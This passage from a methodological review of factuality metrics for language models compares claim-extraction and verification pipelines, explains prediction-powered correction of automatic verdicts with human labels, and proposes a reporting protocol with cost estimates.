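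FaStfact also changes the recall term. Its target K′ is the number of claims that people think the answer contains, so the target no longer depends on other models' answers. But this removes the penalty for saying very little, because an answer with a single true claim gets full marks.

*ElementCheck* starts from whole sentences. A model identifies the entities in a sentence and links the pairs that the sentence connects, such as Lindqvist and the Halden Medal. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link, turns the uncertain ones into new claims, and searches again.

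The paper mapped the human verdicts from FaStfact's benchmark back to the sentences they came from. This table shows balanced accuracy on 2,468 sentences that all three systems covered, using GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Supported or not (%) | Supported, refuted or not enough evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| VeriScore | 74.4 | 51.8 |
| FaStfact | 65.1 | 48.0 |

ElementCheck was better than VeriScore at telling refuted sentences from unconfirmed ones, but not at the two-way distinction that factual precision uses. FaStfact did worst, even though the labels came from corrections to its own lists. A method can evidently get many verdicts wrong even when its average score is close to the human one.

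The second search seems to be the most useful part of ElementCheck. In a test that made it available for every sentence, it raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% and the share of unsupported sentences the verifier caught from 16% to 52%. Without a second search, doubling the number of snippets or retrieving full pages slightly lowered balanced accuracy.

*TriQua* keeps facts together for checking but scores their parts separately. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers. The sentence about Lindqvist's medal might become (Mara Lindqvist, won, Halden Medal) with the qualifiers "time: 1974" and "reason: work on zeolites". The verifier checks the year together with the medal, but if the year is wrong, only one of the three units is marked wrong. The score counts each repeated unit only once.

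The paper tested this on the human-labelled ChatGPT biographies from FActScore. With the largest Qwen model tested, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses plain triples. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models tested, but its lead over VeriScore was always less than a point. Some of that gain may reflect how the biographies were split for human labelling, because TriQua's units may be closer in size to the ones people labelled.

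The simplest option for short texts is not to split them. When the TriQua paper tested claims that came with their evidence, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, the lead over TriQua grew to four points. The test did not require searching for evidence, though, and a verifier that judged a long answer whole would reject all of it for one error.

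None of these comparisons measures whether a second run would extract the same claims, so the evidence for better extraction and better units shows little about reproducibility. It mostly concerns accuracy, measured against standards that often favour the new method.

### Correcting scores with human labels

Developers can also keep an imperfect pipeline and estimate its error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with automatic verdicts on a much larger set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies this method to AI evaluation.

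Let f be the automatic verdict on a claim and y the human one, each 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported". The estimate is

corrected precision = average of f on the unlabelled claims + average of (y − f) on the labelled claims

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of 10,000 claims. People then check another 400 claims, drawn at random from the same model's answers:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
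|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 312 | 8 | 320 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Total** | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The verifier wrongly rejected 40 of the 400 claims and wrongly accepted 8, so it accepted 32 too few, or 8 percentage points. Correcting for this raises the precision from 80% to 88%.

The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. If the claims are independent, the 95% margin here is about ±3.4 points, slightly worse than the ±3.2 points from the 400 human labels alone. Adding the automatic verdicts improves precision only if the difference between the human label and the automatic verdict (y − f) varies less than the human label (y) does. The verifier therefore has to be better when the model being tested is more accurate. If people accept 60% of the model's claims, the verifier can disagree with them on up to about 24%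 of claims, but if they accept 88%, the limit is about 11%.

A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this problem by giving the automatic verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.46. The estimate is still 88%, but the margin shrinks to ±2.6 points, about what 600 human labels would give. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a different correction beats human labels alone only if the model judge is accurate enough.

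The labelled claims must be a random sample, or the researchers must know each claim's chance of selection. Labelling only the claims on which two verifiers disagree does not meet this requirement. Researchers can still label more of the claims they expect to be difficult. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies a version of prediction-powered inference that divides the items into groups and corrects each group separately. For a claim pipeline, the groups could be accepted and rejected claims.

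Having people check the extracted claims corrects only the verdicts. If the extractor left out the year of Lindqvist's medal, nobody would check it. To also correct errors in how answers are split into claims, people would have to list the claims themselves for a random sample of answers and score each answer from their list. The same formula then works with answer scores in place of verdicts, and it also accounts for related errors within an answer.

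Using one model's correction for another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report whether the models shared a set of human labels, and justify the sharing if they did. It also recommends reporting the judge's accuracy for each model, with confidence intervals. If the judge is clearly more accurate on one model's answers, a shared correction can't be trusted to compare the two.

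### A reporting protocol

Content analysis suggests checks that would make a claim score easier to trust. Published studies already use some of them, and the others are inferences from content analysis or from the evaluation of model judges.

| What to do | Basis |
|---|---|
| Define a claim in writing, with rules for doubtful cases, before scoring | Published: PropSegmEnt's instructions to raters; in part, OpenAI's prompts |
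| Score every model with two extractors from different companies | Inference; Yao did this for opinions |
| Run the pipeline at least twice on the same answers | Published: Amatya and colleagues |
| Report kappa or alpha for verdicts and relevance | Published: Amatya and colleagues |
| Report a chance-corrected coefficient for the claim lists | Inference; PropSegmEnt reports F1 between human raters |
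| Report claims per answer and the share of refusals | Published, usually separately: Magomere and colleagues for claims, Min and colleagues for refusals |
| Calculate intervals by answer, not by claim | Published in a similar form: Amatya and colleagues compare models question by question |
| Have people label random answers from each model, and report scores with and without the correction | Published for model judges; inference for claim pipelines |

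The written definition could be as short as "Write one claim for each property of a person or event. List times, places and reasons separately. Leave out any claim that another one entails." These rules give the seven-claim list for the Lindqvist answer. Other rules would be just as defensible, but two extractors need to reach the same result by following whichever set the researchers choose. If they don't, the researchers need to revise the rules and test them on new answers.

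The agreement coefficient for claim lists is the hardest change to implement, because someone must first adapt the existing unitizing coefficients to claims that share words. Until then, researchers could match the two lists by mutual entailment and report F1 and the number of claims in each list. They should also report every model's score under both extractors. If the same model leads under both by more than the margin of error, low agreement between the lists matters less for the ranking.

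To calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between models, researchers can draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the claims from each model's answers to those questions, and recalculate the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. It includes uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of extractor or errors in the verdicts, so researchers should state what it includes.

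### Cost

The automatic checks needn't take much compute. Running two extractors twice each means four runs per answer, and four runs of FaStfact use about as many tokens as one run of VeriScore. Researchers could also limit the extra runs to a random subset of answers. With 500 answers, doing the other three runs on only 100 of them adds 300 runs to the original 500, which is 60% more compute if the extractors use about the same amount.

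Human labelling takes the most time. For FaStfact's benchmark, Wan and colleagues report that each annotator spent 10 to 16.5 hours on 40 answers, or 15 to 25 minutes per answer. They also report a total of over 500 hours for 400 answers, or at least 75 minutes per answer, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. At those rates, labelling 100 answers from each of two models would take between 50 and 250 hours. That is reasonable for a published comparison or a release decision, but not for every checkpoint during training.

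### Is a biased pipeline good enough for comparing versions?

A developer comparing two versions of one model may not need these changes if the versions write in much the same way, for example after a small change that leaves the length of answers and the number of refusals almost the same. If a fixed pipeline scores both versions five points too low, the difference between them is still correct. But the developer would have to keep the extractor, the verifier and, ideally, the search results unchanged.

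But training often changes the things that affect the bias. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with Wikipedia, the ranking changed among versions of one Llama model, some of which refused far less often or wrote much shorter answers than others. Comparing claim counts and refusal rates is therefore a useful first check. If either changes noticeably, the assumption of equal bias is doubtful, and the developer needs human labels for both versions. Even if neither changes, the versions may differ in how much filler they write or how obscure their claims are.

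Comparisons need more care when two models are nearly tied, as successive versions of a model often are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that even a modest remaining bias can then make the worse one look better.
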